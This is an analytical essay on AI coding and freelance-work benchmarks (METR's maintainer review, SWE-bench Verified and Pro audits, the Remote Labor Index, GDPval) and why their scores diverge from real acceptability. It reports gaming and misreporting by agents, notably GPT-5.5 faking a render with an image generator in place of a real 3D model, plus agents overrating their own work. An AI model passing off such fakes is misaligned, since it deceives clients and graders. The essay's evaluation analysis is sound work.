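Maintainers disagree about what is good enough to merge, so some rejections are weak evidence about the agent's work. To measure this disagreement, METR mixed 47 human-written patches into the reviews. These were the original fixes. All of them passed the tests, and the projects had merged them. The maintainers in the study would have merged only 68% of them. They rated 85% of the 47 as at least 80% of the way to being mergeable, so they often considered the patches they rejected to be close.

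This 68% is the human baseline, the share of human patches that maintainers would merge under the same grading. METR divides each agent's merge rate by it. If maintainers would merge 34% of an agent's patches, the adjusted rate is 34/68, or 50%, which means they would merge the agent's patches half as often as human patches that had already been accepted once. The adjustment doesn't affect test scores, because the human patches always passed the tests.

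After the adjustment, the agents' merge rates were on average 24.2 percentage points lower than their test scores. Without it, the gap was 34.9 points. Together, these two gaps imply roughly the following averages across the five models:

| | Pass the tests | Maintainers would merge |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' patches | 58% | 23% |
| Human patches | 100% | 68% |
| Agents relative to humans | 58% | 34% |

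Maintainers would have merged about 40% of the agents' test-passing patches, compared with 68% of the human ones. The agents' rate was about 42% lower than the human rate, a shortfall METR describes as roughly half.

Dividing by the baseline works perfectly only if maintainers err in one direction. Let g be the share of test-passing patches that are really mergeable, and f the chance that a maintainer approves one that isn't. If all the human patches were good, then

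merge rate among test-passing patches = 0.68g + f(1 − g)

METR's method in effect assumes that maintainers never accept a bad patch (f = 0), which makes g about 58%. If they accepted one bad patch in ten, g would be about 51%, and the agents would look somewhat worse.

The baseline is also uncertain because it comes from only 47 patches. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 54% to 80%. The adjusted gap would be about 15 points at the low end and 29 at the high end, which is substantial in either case. METR's published margins of error don't include this uncertainty.

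The comparison is unfair to the agents in other ways. Each agent had one attempt, while most human developers revise their patches after feedback, and METR used the versions that projects finally merged. Some maintainers may also have recognised a patch that had been in their project for years. METR therefore warns against treating the result as an equal comparison of people and AI. It also doesn't claim that agents can't produce mergeable work, since better prompts and a round of feedback might fix many of the problems.

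But METR also made things easier for the agents. It removed leftover debugging files from their patches and told maintainers to ignore missing tests, a fault that all four test-passing submissions had in the 2025 study. METR told the maintainers that the patches had passed a set of tests, but they couldn't use continuous integration, the automatic checks that normally run on every pull request. This might have led them to miss faults or to be more cautious.

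The gap appeared in all three projects, at 18 points in scikit-learn, 23 in Sphinx and 43 in pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, so it is impossible to tell whether their results reflect the project's strictness or the reviewer's. The average of 24 points might have been quite different with other maintainers.

METR also expressed the gap in terms of time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was about 50 minutes based on test results and about 8 minutes based on the maintainers' judgments. Most SWE-bench Verified tasks are similar in length, so both estimates required some extrapolation, but the difference between them is large.

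### Why maintainers turned patches down

Maintainers chose among three main reasons for rejecting a patch: it didn't properly fix the issue, it broke other code, or its quality was too low. Low quality included wordy code and code that ignored the project's conventions. The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more cases where it passed without properly fixing the issue. Claude Opus 4 got few additional patches merged. Mainly, patches that would previously have failed the tests now failed only on quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mostly on quality, where GPT-5 was clearly weaker than the Claude models.

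Code quality is partly a matter of taste. In LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human* (2026), Simon Ritter of the Java company Azul argues that good style "comes down to the maintainer's opinion". But the same maintainers also judged the human patches, so taste alone explains the gap only if they particularly disliked something about the way agents write code. Even that would matter in practice, because the maintainers decide what to merge.

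The gap also remained when METR used a more forgiving standard, which counted a patch as a success if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. Most of the human patches met this standard, but the agents' scores on it were still only about half their test scores.

*What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites an earlier finding that a flaw in how SWE-bench Verified checks patches let incorrect ones pass, and that these made up an average of 7.8% of the passing patches across three systems. METR's maintainers rejected about 60% of the agents' test-passing patches, so such errors would account for a small part of the rejections.

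### Whether merge rates are rising more slowly

Between mid-2024 and late 2025, the models' adjusted merge rates rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than their test scores. METR treats this as weak evidence. The standard error is 5.5 points, so the difference isn't significant at the 5% level, and it depends on which models are in the sample. When METR counted only models that were the best available at their release, which excluded GPT-5, the difference fell to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1. In the Sphinx and pytest projects, merge rates rose over 20 points a year more slowly than test scores, but in scikit-learn they rose 12 points a year faster.

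Even a reliable difference of 9.6 points would not mean that agents were falling behind on quality. METR's adjusted and unadjusted results together imply that test scores rose by about 28 points a year and adjusted merge rates by about 18. If a constant 58% of test-passing patches had been mergeable, merge rates would have risen by about 16 points a year (58% of 28). The slower rise in merge rates is therefore what one would expect if agents' test-passing work stayed about as mergeable as before.

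The Entropic Thoughts blog post *Are LLMs not getting better?* reanalysed METR's merge rates and concluded that language models hadn't improved at programming for over a year. It compared trends by leaving out one model at a time, fitting each trend to the others and measuring how well it predicted the missing model's merge rate. A flat line had the smallest average squared error, at 0.0100, compared with 0.0117 for a single step upwards in late 2024 and 0.0129 for a steady rise.

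With five models, this test can't support such a strong conclusion. The flat line typically missed the merge rate by about 10 percentage points and the rising line by about 11. Leaving out one point in five also tends to favour the simplest line, because only four points remain for estimating a slope. A reader who replied to a copy of *Are LLMs not getting better?* on the forum LessWrong also pointed out that METR's five models mixed flagship and mid-range products, and didn't include Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, which many programmers considered a clear step forward.

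### Evidence from 2026 models

No comparable public study seems to have used human reviewers to assess newer models' code. METR's *Notes*, where the March study appeared, listed no follow-up by mid-November 2026. The best direct evidence therefore concerns agents more than a year old. Two benchmarks from autumn 2026 test newer models on the things reviewers ask for, but they grade the work with programs instead of human reviewers.

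In *SWE-Gate*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected requirements from real code reviews, such as keeping a change compatible with existing users' code. With the help of AI models, they then planted bugs in other projects where a similar requirement made sense. Each of the 303 tasks has one set of tests for the bug and another for the requirement. In one task, the agent has to make a program raise an error when it meets an unsupported type of data, and the error message must name the type. An agent could easily make the program raise the error but leave the type out of the message.

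GPT-5.5 fixed the bug in 227 tasks whose instructions stated the requirement, but its fix broke the requirement in 67 of them (30%). Across the four models that He and colleagues tested, the share was 34%. When the instructions left the requirement out, about half of the working fixes broke it. These percentages don't carry over to ordinary issues, because the benchmark includes only tasks in which a natural fix could pass the first set of tests and fail the second. The results show that some failures come from not knowing what a reviewer wants and that others persist even when the agent has been told.

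The second benchmark tests whether agents follow the written rules that projects give contributors. In *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?*, Dang, Goh and colleagues (2026) turned the documentation of the 12 SWE-bench Verified projects into 823 automatic checks. One rule, from the mathematics library SymPy, limits the first line of the message describing a change to 71 characters. The researchers ran four models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash, on all 500 tasks with two scaffolds each. The agents solved between 75% and 94% of the tasks, depending on the model and scaffold. But in the runs that solved the task, they broke an average of 7.7 rules, out of an average of 22.6 that applied.

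The agents often hadn't read the rules. They were told where to find them but tried to open them in only 29% of runs. When Dang and colleagues put all the rules in a single file and told the agents to read it, the average number of violations fell only to 6.6. It is unclear how much these violations would matter to a maintainer. About half were about how the agent worked, such as not running the tests before submitting, and wouldn't show in the patch. A maintainer can also fix an overlong message in seconds. Human contributors presumably break some of these rules too, and without a human baseline nobody can tell how much worse the agents are.

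### When tests reject valid work

Tests can also be too strict, which makes agents look worse than they are. The original developers wrote SWE-bench's tests to check their own fixes, so a different but equally good fix can fail them. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* explains that a patch must also pass tests that the code passed before the fix, to show that it hasn't broken anything else.

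OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports many faulty tasks in SWE-bench Verified, which was meant to solve this problem. Three software engineers had reviewed each of the 1,699 candidate tasks before OpenAI chose the set. In a second audit, at least six engineers examined each of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details that the task didn't, and in 18.8% they checked for functions that the description didn't mention. Another 5.1% had various other problems.

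In one task with overly strict tests, the agent has to make a diagram tool for Python code take account of type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of data it expects. The tests try to load a function called `get_annotation`, the name the original developer chose. The task description never mentions that name, so a correct solution that uses a different one fails immediately. In another task, the description covers only one of the three bugs the original developer fixed, but the tests check all three.

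The 138 tasks were selected for difficulty, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. It amounts to 82 tasks, or about 16% of the 500. If no agent could solve those, the highest possible score would be about 84%. But DeepSeek V4 Flash with the OpenHands scaffold, one of the agents Dang and colleagues tested, solved 94.4% of the 500, so it must have solved at least 54 of the 82.

Agents can pass unfair tests if the answer was in their training data. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could reproduce parts of original fixes or task descriptions from memory, presumably because the projects are public and were in the training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required an option that the task description didn't, and GPT-5.2 recalled its name from the project's release notes. A high score on SWE-bench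 Verified may therefore reflect memory as well as skill, and OpenAI stopped reporting results on it in February 2026.

OpenAI recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of these tasks, in which an automated search first flagged 286 as suspicious. AI agents then investigated each of those, and a researcher who reviewed their findings judged 200 to be broken. Five engineers per task, working separately, put the number at 249. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken.

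Some tests in SWE-Bench Pro reject good solutions, but others have "low coverage", meaning that an incomplete fix could pass. The engineers most often chose low coverage as the main problem for 9.4% of all tasks. The figure from the AI-assisted review was only 4.1%. OpenAI has some interest in blaming the tests when its models fail, so it is more credible when it reports that some tests are too easy.

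METR assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests, so overly strict tests could weaken its result. METR checked this assumption on 31 failed patches covering 27 issues, and found that only one issue had a valid patch that the tests had wrongly rejected. The 31 patches were not a random sample, but if the same rate held for all failed patches, the adjusted merge rate would rise by only about two percentage points, leaving most of the gap.

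This is compatible with OpenAI's much higher count of flawed tasks. OpenAI looked for flaws in tasks that a strong model often failed, and a patch that fails an unfair test may also be wrong for other reasons. Repairing the tests wouldn't necessarily bring test scores and merge rates closer together. If a repaired test accepts a correct but badly written patch that it used to reject, the agent's test score rises and its merge rate stays the same.

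### Freelance prices without clients

In 2025, OpenAI researchers tried to make coding scores more meaningful by giving them a dollar value. *SWE-Lancer*, by Miserendino, Wang and colleagues, used more than 1,400 software jobs from the freelance site Upwork, for which clients had paid a total of $1 million. An agent "earned" the price of a job if its work passed. Programming work had to pass tests that professional engineers had written to imitate a user working with the software. In a second group of tasks, the agent chose between freelancers' proposals and passed if it picked the same one as the manager who had originally hired for the job.

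The prices were what clients had paid human freelancers, so jobs that clients had valued more highly counted for more. None of those clients saw the agents' work, so an agent could "earn" $1,000 for code that passed the tests but that the client would have sent back.

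## Freelance projects judged by whether a client would accept them

The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI launched the Remote Labor Index in October 2025. Like SWE-Lancer, it uses jobs from the freelance market, but people review everything the agent delivers and judge whether a client would accept it. Its main measure is the automation rate, the share of projects on which the evaluators find the agent's work acceptable and at least as good as the professional's. The best agent's automation rate was 2.5% at launch and 41.3% in November 2026. These figures reflect the judgment of trained workers and subject experts who imagine themselves as the client, rather than decisions by actual clients.

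### Where the projects came from

Mazeika and colleagues started from the 64 categories on the freelance site Upwork. They posted a job in each of the 43 categories they considered suitable and asked the freelancers they hired to sell them past work, including the brief, the input files and the finished deliverable. They paid between $15 and $200 per project. The 358 freelancers, who had completed an average of 89 previous jobs on the site, supplied 550 projects, and the researchers kept fewer than half. Another 33 projects came from people whose work the researchers had found online. The final set has 240 projects in 23 categories. The largest include video, 3D modelling, graphic design, game development, audio and architecture.

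The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. A few much larger projects, up to 450 hours and $22,500, raise the averages to 28.9 hours and $633. The professionals reported these figures themselves, and some of the prices are estimates of the work's value rather than amounts a client paid.

The benchmark leaves out jobs that involve physical work, a team or regular contact with the client. It also leaves out work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking, and work that evaluators couldn't view in a web browser, such as desktop applications. Most legal work is missing because it contains personal information. The researchers excluded content writing because AI could already do many of those projects, and including them would have revealed little.

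These choices affect the score in opposite directions. Leaving out writing that AI can already do lowers it. The mix of projects probably lowers it too, because software, which agents are fairly good at, makes up a larger share of individual Upwork jobs than of the site's list of categories. Leaving out work that depends on talking to the client probably raises the score. An automation rate of 41.3% therefore doesn't mean an agent could do 41.3% of the jobs on Upwork.

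Mazeika and colleagues also replaced company names in the briefs, put every brief under the same three headings, and went back to freelancers for missing material until each project had everything needed to complete it. They kept the client's wording where they could, but a real client's first message may well contain less information than these briefs.

### One verdict for the whole project

An evaluator compares the agent's files with the professional's and gives one of three scores, with a written reason:

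- **1:** The agent's work doesn't satisfy the brief as well as the professional's, or its quality is much lower, so a reasonable client would not accept it.
- **2:** The agent's work satisfies the brief as well as the professional's, and a reasonable client would accept it.
- **3:** The agent's work meets the conditions for a 2 and is also better overall than the professional's.

A score of 2 or 3 counts as a success. Three evaluators judge each deliverable separately, and the majority decides. At launch, evaluators agreed with one another 94.4% of the time.

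After giving up on rubrics, Mazeika and colleagues modelled this method on how reviewers assess scientific papers and grant applications. One of their published briefs shows why a rubric is hard to write for such work. The brief is for a browser game in which the player merges falling objects. The game has to be smaller than 5 MB, run on phones and show the score at the top of the screen. Those requirements are easy to check, but the brief also requires a "gratifying" sound when two objects merge. A rubric can include an item for that, but marking it takes the same kind of judgment that the rubric was supposed to replace. Evaluators did reject web games that worked but looked amateurish.

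### How the first agents failed

Mazeika and colleagues sorted the evaluators' written reasons from roughly 400 evaluations into four kinds of fault. One deliverable could have several.

| Fault | Share of deliverables | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Poor quality | 45.6% | Child-like drawings made of simple shapes |
| Incomplete work | 35.7% | A video lasting eight seconds instead of eight minutes |
| Corrupt or unusable files | 17.6% | An empty file |
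| Inconsistency | 14.8% | A house that changes appearance between 3D views |

These shares probably understate how common each fault was, because evaluators stopped once they found a flaw that made the work unusable. For example, an evaluator who rejected a video for being only eight seconds long had little reason to comment on the drawing as well.

Scale AI describes a jewellery project with several of these faults. The agent had to change the cut of the diamond in a picture of a ring. It ignored the picture and sent two newly generated images, which looked amateurish and showed two different rings.

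The few successes were mostly in audio and images. Agents made sound effects for a retro video game, separated a singer's voice from the accompaniment and joined voice-overs to opening and closing music. They also made some acceptable logos, written reports and interactive charts. Manus, a ready-made agent, made two Halloween advertisements for Facebook that combined the client's pictures of food with a discount code.

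According to Mazeika and colleagues, agents did well when the job was mainly processing text or creating an image. They often failed when they had to check their work by looking at it closely or using it, as in architecture and game development, because they couldn't find and fix their own mistakes. Scale AI concluded that agents were good at creating things from scratch but bad at complex editing and at following precise briefs with many steps. That explanation fits less well, since agents succeeded at separating a voice from its accompaniment, which is editing.

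### Scores from October 2025 to November 2026

The last column of this table converts each automation rate into a number of projects.

| Results | Agent | Automation rate | Projects (of 240) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch, October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
| Best before July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.17% | 10 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
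| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% | 43 |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | 50 |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | 51 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

Mazeika and colleagues planned to score agents on 230 private projects and to publish the other ten as examples. But the published rates match whole numbers of projects out of 240, so the scores seem to include the ten public projects. If an agent had learned the answers to all ten from the internet, its score would rise by at most about four percentage points.

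Small differences in the early scores mean little. The leaderboard in Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* gives no margins of error, and every agent on it from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Opus 4.6 had between two and ten projects accepted. Elo ratings separated the agents tested at launch somewhat better. Manus had 509 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 411, against 1,000 for the professionals. Those ratings imply that Manus would win about 64% of comparisons with Gemini, even though almost none of either agent's work was acceptable.

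Manus also did better on cheap projects. It completed 2.5% of the projects, but they were worth $1,720, or 1.2% of the $143,991 total.

Fable 5 has two reported scores, 16.1% and 15.8%. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, and other reports that July gave 16.1%. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, the evaluation had covered only 218 of the 240 projects when the US government restricted access to the model. A score of 16.1% corresponds to 35 successes out of 218. If Fable 5 had failed all 22 missing projects, its score would have been 14.6%. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds that the missing projects were spread evenly across fields and levels of difficulty. The Center for AI Safety now gives 15.8%, which matches 38 successes out of 240. The center most likely finished the evaluation once access returned, and Fable 5 succeeded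 on three of the remaining 22 projects.

### Who produced the latest figure

The 41.3% comes from a results table in *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's product page for its own model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) dates the release to 9 November. The product page doesn't name the people who ran the agents or graded the work, and it refers readers to the model's system card for methods.

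Scale Labs probably graded Anthropic's result on the Remote Labor Index, but this is not confirmed. The Center for AI Safety says that Scale runs the human evaluations, and the Center invites developers to contact Scale to have a model evaluated. The Decoder, however, credits the Center's own staff with the evaluations. Most of the projects are private, so Anthropic could hardly have produced a score for all 240 without help from the benchmark's makers. Anthropic also marks a robotics result in the same table as run internally, but doesn't mark the Remote Labor Index result that way.

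Fable 5.2 succeeded on 56 more of the 240 projects than Fable 5.1, an increase of 23 percentage points. The standard error of the difference is about four points, so the increase is too large to be chance, whoever graded the projects. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, argues that this result alone establishes that the model can handle tasks that were previously impossible. The totals don't quite prove this, because earlier models may between them have completed many of the 99 projects that Fable 5.2 completed. But Fable 5.2 must have succeeded on at least 48 projects that Opus 5.5 failed.

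The same table shows that models with nearly equal relative ratings can have very different acceptance rates. On AA-Briefcase, a benchmark of knowledge work, Opus 5.5 has an Elo rating of 1800 and Fable 5.2 has 1785. On the Remote Labor Index, Fable 5.2 succeeds almost twice as often as Opus 5.5. The kind of work may explain part of the difference. Anthropic describes Fable 5.2 as its best model for 3D design, hardware and motion, and the Remote Labor Index includes a lot of 3D and video work. However, Hong found that Fable 5.2 didn't meet the employee standard on Epoch's office work.

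The rise also looks more abrupt in percentages than it would if measured by the quality of the work. Suppose quality follows a bell curve and the client accepts work above a fixed threshold. The best agent's average quality would then be 1.96 standard deviations below the threshold at an acceptance rate of 2.5%, 1.00 below at 15.8% and 0.22 below at 41.3%. Average quality would have improved by 0.96 standard deviations in about eight months and by 0.78 in the next four. Monthly progress would have been about 1.6 times as fast in the later period, while the monthly gain in percentage points was almost four times as large.

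### Better models or a better set-up

Both the models and the test setup changed between October 2025 and July 2026. At launch, Mazeika and colleagues ran most models in OpenHands, which works through a command line, or in a scaffold from Scale AI that let the model use a mouse and keyboard. For the July results, the Center for AI Safety used two coding agents that developers use every day, Claude Code for Anthropic's models and Codex CLI for OpenAI's, and added the ability to operate graphical programs. It also gave the agents far more time, access to professional software and, for projects that needed one, a powerful graphics processor.

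The spending limit rose from $30 per project to $50, and to $150 for Fable 5, whose tokens cost more. The launch agents handed in bad work after spending an average of $2.34 on a deliverable, and they never reached the $30 limit, so a higher limit alone would probably have changed little.

The critic is a second agent that reviews each deliverable before the evaluators see it, and its feedback gives the working agent a reason to keep working. The Center added it because agents tended to be too optimistic about their own work. This check should catch many of the launch agents' faults, such as missing files and videos of the wrong length. It should help less with poor drawing, unless the working agent can draw better when told to.

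Telling an agent to check its own work may not be enough. In 2025, Mazeika and colleagues instructed Claude Sonnet 4.5 to inspect screenshots of its files and look for errors in its code, and it completed only five projects. They did not run it without those instructions, so the instructions may have helped a little.

The Center reports that the critic improves results but gives no figures. Measuring its effect would require running the same model with and without it. The closest comparison is from the launch, when GPT-5 completed four projects in OpenHands and two in the mouse-and-keyboard scaffold. A difference of two projects could easily be due to chance.

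Judging by the July scores, better models probably account for well over half of the rise from 10 completed projects to 38. Fable 5 completed 18 more projects than Opus 4.8, and this gain is probably due mainly to the model because both ran in Claude Code with a critic. Fable 5's larger budget may also have contributed, although the Center set it to make up for the higher token price. Opus 4.8 completed ten more projects than Opus 4.6, which could be due to the model, the set-up or both.

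The most useful comparison for November is between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2. If both ran in the same set-up, the difference between them is again due to the model, but Anthropic's product page doesn't give the scaffold or the budget. Fable 5.2 is also cheaper, at $8 per million input tokens instead of $10 and $40 per million output tokens instead of $50, so the same budget would buy 25% more tokens.

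### What each attempt costs

The break-even calculation works for money as well as time. If we ignore the cost of review, trying an agent first saves money when the chance that the client will accept its work is higher than the cost of the attempt divided by the professional's price. A larger budget can therefore raise the automation rate and still leave the client worse off, because each attempt costs more.

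The median project pays $200, so an attempt that used Fable 5's full $150 limit would need a 75% chance of acceptance to break even. At a 15.8% acceptance rate, the attempt would have to cost less than about $32. The Center set the spending limits so that agents would reach them on only a few projects. Typical attempts therefore cost less than $150, but the Center hasn't published the average.

The launch agents were so cheap that even a very low success rate could cover their cost. At $2.34 an attempt, the break-even rate for a $200 project is 1.2%, and Manus succeeded on 2.5%. But this leaves out the cost of checking the work. An evaluator typically spent 11 minutes on a judgment, which would cost about $4 at the professionals' average earnings of about $22 an hour. Including that cost raises the break-even rate to roughly 3%, slightly more than Manus achieved.

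Mazeika and colleagues measure savings with a figure they call autoflation, the fall in the cost of all the projects when the client always uses the cheapest method that works:

autoflation = 1 − (total cost using the cheapest successful method for each project) / (total cost using professionals)

Suppose a professional charges $200 for one project and $800 for another. If an agent can do only the cheaper one, for $5, the total falls from $1,000 to $805 and autoflation is 19.5%. This assumes the client knows in advance which project the agent can do. In practice, the client would also pay for the failed attempt at the $800 project and for someone to discover that it had failed.

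### A bathroom and a faked render

One project in the benchmark is to redesign a flat. The client supplies a scanned floor plan from the property register, a closer plan of the bathroom, photographs and some measurements. The client asks for three bathroom designs, with a wall-hung toilet in a given position, and six furniture layouts for the flat.

The designer has to deliver nearly 30 files that are consistent with one another. Each bathroom design needs at least three renders (realistic pictures made from a 3D model), one of them from above, and a sheet showing the materials. The client also wants the 3D model in two formats. Each furniture layout needs its own plan with dimensions in feet and inches, though the floor plan is in metres. The client also wants plans of the lighting, electrical outlets, floor finishes and toilet installation for the layout the designer thinks best. The designer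 has to redraw the scanned plan to scale as well.

The Center for AI Safety reports that GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a render of a bathroom. The picture it delivered was attractive, but its 3D model was a misshapen set of blocks with no surface materials.

This matters to the client because a render of an accurate model shows what will fit in the room. A generated picture can show a bath that is too long for the wall or a window that doesn't exist. The client might choose a design from the picture and discover the problem only when the builder arrives.

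The fake would have passed an automated test that the picture is at least 1,200 pixels wide, as the brief specifies. A grader who compared only the agents' pictures might have ranked GPT-5.5 highly. Somebody has to open the 3D model and look at its shape to find the problem. The Center also gives this as a reason its experimental automated judge was too generous.

The fake reached the evaluators even though GPT-5.5 worked with a critic. Either the critic missed it or the budget ran out before the agent had made a proper render. A critic that looks mainly at pictures could encourage such fakes, because generating an attractive image is quicker than building a good 3D model.

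Fable 5 produced more accurate floor plans and more detailed models than GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, but the Center judged that a client would not accept its work on this project as finished. The Center reached the same verdict on Fable 5's advertisement for the tree-care firm and its version of an engagement ring with a new stone. The ring project appears to be the one for which an agent sent two mismatched pictures in 2025. Fable 5 delivered a 3D model and convincing renders, but the Center criticized the lazy, rounded design of the prongs that hold the stone.

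### How reliable the verdicts are

An agreement rate of 94.4% sounds impressive, but it is easy to agree when nearly everything fails. Suppose two evaluators never opened the files and each passed 2.9% of deliverables at random. They would agree whenever both failed a deliverable or both passed it:

0.971² + 0.029² ≈ 94.4%

The published agreement rate is therefore almost no evidence that evaluators could recognise the few acceptable deliverables. At an automation rate of about 41%, evaluators who accepted work at random at that rate would agree only 52% of the time, so high agreement would be much stronger evidence. Mazeika and colleagues expected agreement to fall as agents' work improved and its faults became harder to spot. The Center for AI Safety published no new agreement rate with its July results.

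Mazeika and colleagues' checks on the verdicts are better evidence. They reviewed every deliverable that the evaluators had passed, which removes most false successes. Two of the paper's authors also judged agents' work on 50 randomly chosen projects and found none that the evaluators had wrongly rejected. With a sample of 50, the true rate of wrongful rejection could still be as high as 5.8%, more than twice the best agent's score at the time. Any error in the launch figures is therefore more likely to have made agents look worse than better. Reviewing every success was practical because there were so few, whereas for Fable 5.2 it would mean reviewing 99 projects.

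The evaluators also knew which deliverable came from the AI. Their training covered common faults in AI work, such as unreadable text in images, and the instructions treated the professional's version as the standard. This helps them find real faults but could also make them look harder for them in the agent's files. The code reviewers surveyed in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* were less willing to accept a revision when they knew an AI had written it.

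### Acceptable, or as good as the professional's

The three-point scale combines whether a client would accept the work with whether it is as good as the professional's. A client who ordered a logo for $200 might be happy with a slightly worse one, especially if it cost $5. But the scale has no score for a logo that is acceptable and satisfies the brief a little less well than the professional's, because a 1 means that the client would reject the logo and a 2 means that it satisfies the brief equally well.

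Work that is worse than a professional's may often still be acceptable. In GDPval, GPT-5 deliverables that had lost to a professional's were most often rated "acceptable but subpar". If evaluators for the Remote Labor Index give such work a 1, the automation rate understates how much of the agents' work clients would accept. Asking evaluators separately whether a client would accept the work would settle this.

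The score is also hard to interpret without a human baseline. Mazeika and colleagues report no test in which evaluators compared a second freelancer's work from the same brief with the first's. They set the professionals' Elo rating at 1,000, but this only fixes the scale. The professional's version can't fail because it is the standard for success. In METR's study, by contrast, maintainers would have merged only 68% of human patches that their projects had already accepted.

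If evaluators took "at least as good" literally and saw some difference between every pair of deliverables, a second freelancer exactly as skilled as the first would succeed half the time, and Fable 5.2's 41.3% would be close to human level. If evaluators instead passed anything a client could reasonably use, the second freelancer might succeed on 90% of projects, and Fable 5.2 would succeed less than half as often. Hiring new freelancers for even 50 of the projects would show which is nearer the truth, and would cost about $32,000 at the average price of $633.

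The benchmark also has no client who can ask for changes. The critic partly makes up for this, but it has only the brief to work from, so it could flag a missing render from above but not a client's unstated dislike of green tiles. A client who saw Fable 5's ring could have asked for sharper prongs in one sentence, and Fable 5 might have fixed them in a few minutes, but under the benchmark's rules the ring fails. The professional's version is what the client ended up with, possibly after several such requests.

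## Professional tasks judged by blind comparison

The Remote Labor Index and OpenAI's GDPval, both described in papers from October 2025, compare AI agents' work with professionals' work. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects in the Remote Labor Index, but in nearly half of GDPval comparisons, experts judged the best agent's work at least as good as the professional's. GDPval's graders pick the version they prefer without knowing who or what made it, and they are not asked whether a client would accept it.

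### How GDPval works

Patwardhan and colleagues started from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product. From each sector they took the mostly digital occupations with the highest total pay, 44 in all, including lawyers, nurses, video editors and concierges. Professionals wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, for a total of 1,320. OpenAI has published 220 of these, five per occupation, and the launch results come from that subset.

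The professionals averaged 14 years of experience. They modelled the tasks on their own past work, and each task went through at least three reviews. In one task, a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii has to write a guide to booking rooms for prospective members. The request comes with one document listing the steps and another containing the screenshots, and the guide must be a branded PDF that works in print and on a screen, so the agent has little to find out for itself.

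A grader from the same occupation reads the request and the input files, ranks the unlabelled deliverables and explains the ranking in writing. Each comparison took over an hour on average. Every model made three attempts at each task, and three graders judged each attempt. That makes 1,980 comparisons and roughly 2,000 hours of expert time per model, compared with about 130 hours for the Remote Labor Index.

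The grading wasn't perfectly blind. OpenAI's models used a lot of em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes mentioned its own name.

Graders agreed with one another 71% of the time, with half credit given when one called a tie and the other picked a winner. Two graders picking winners at random would agree 50% of the time, so a single verdict is fairly weak evidence about a deliverable. The average over 1,980 comparisons is much more reliable.

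### Scores since the launch

At launch, Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest, winning or tying 47.6% of comparisons. The result is more credible because OpenAI had no obvious reason to favour a competitor's model.

Patwardhan and colleagues described the best models as approaching parity with experts. But when ties count as successes, parity is above 50%. Suppose two equally skilled professionals did the same tasks and graders called a tie in 20% of comparisons. Each would win 40%, so each would win or tie 60%. Claude's rate of 47.6%, which includes ties, was therefore more than 2.4 percentage points below parity.

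Later models passed that level.

| Reported | Model | Wins or ties |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1 | 47.6% |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.2 | 71% |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 74% |
| April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.3% |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.4 | 83.0% |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 84.9% |

Brand and Burnham split the February scores into wins and ties against the professional's work. GPT-5.2 won 50% of comparisons and tied 21%, while GPT-5.2 Pro won 60% and tied 14%. The Pro version's win rate was ten points higher, though its combined score was only three points higher.

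The 74% score is the latest that clearly comes from human graders. Patwardhan and colleagues attribute it to comparisons against industry experts in a 2026 conference poster. OpenAI published the April scores in *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) without saying who graded the work. Experts probably did, because Epoch AI describes the public GDPval leaderboard as using blind expert comparisons.

Some of the rise may have little to do with better work. Brand and Burnham found that about 5% of the public tasks assume a date that has since passed. One task is to write an analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025, which is easier once that period is over.

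OpenAI's launch pages for its next two flagship models give no GDPval win rate. *GPT‑5.6* (July 2026) lists GDPval-AA ratings instead, and *GPT-6 Astra* (September) lists neither.

### GDPval-AA is a different measure

GDPval-AA uses GDPval's public tasks, but AI models judge the work, comparing agents only with one another. Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations* states that each agent gets a command line and web access, and that blind pairwise comparisons produce Elo ratings. Gemini 3 Pro was the only judge at first. According to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*, the second version uses a rotating panel of three leading models, which makes the result depend less on any one judge's quirks.

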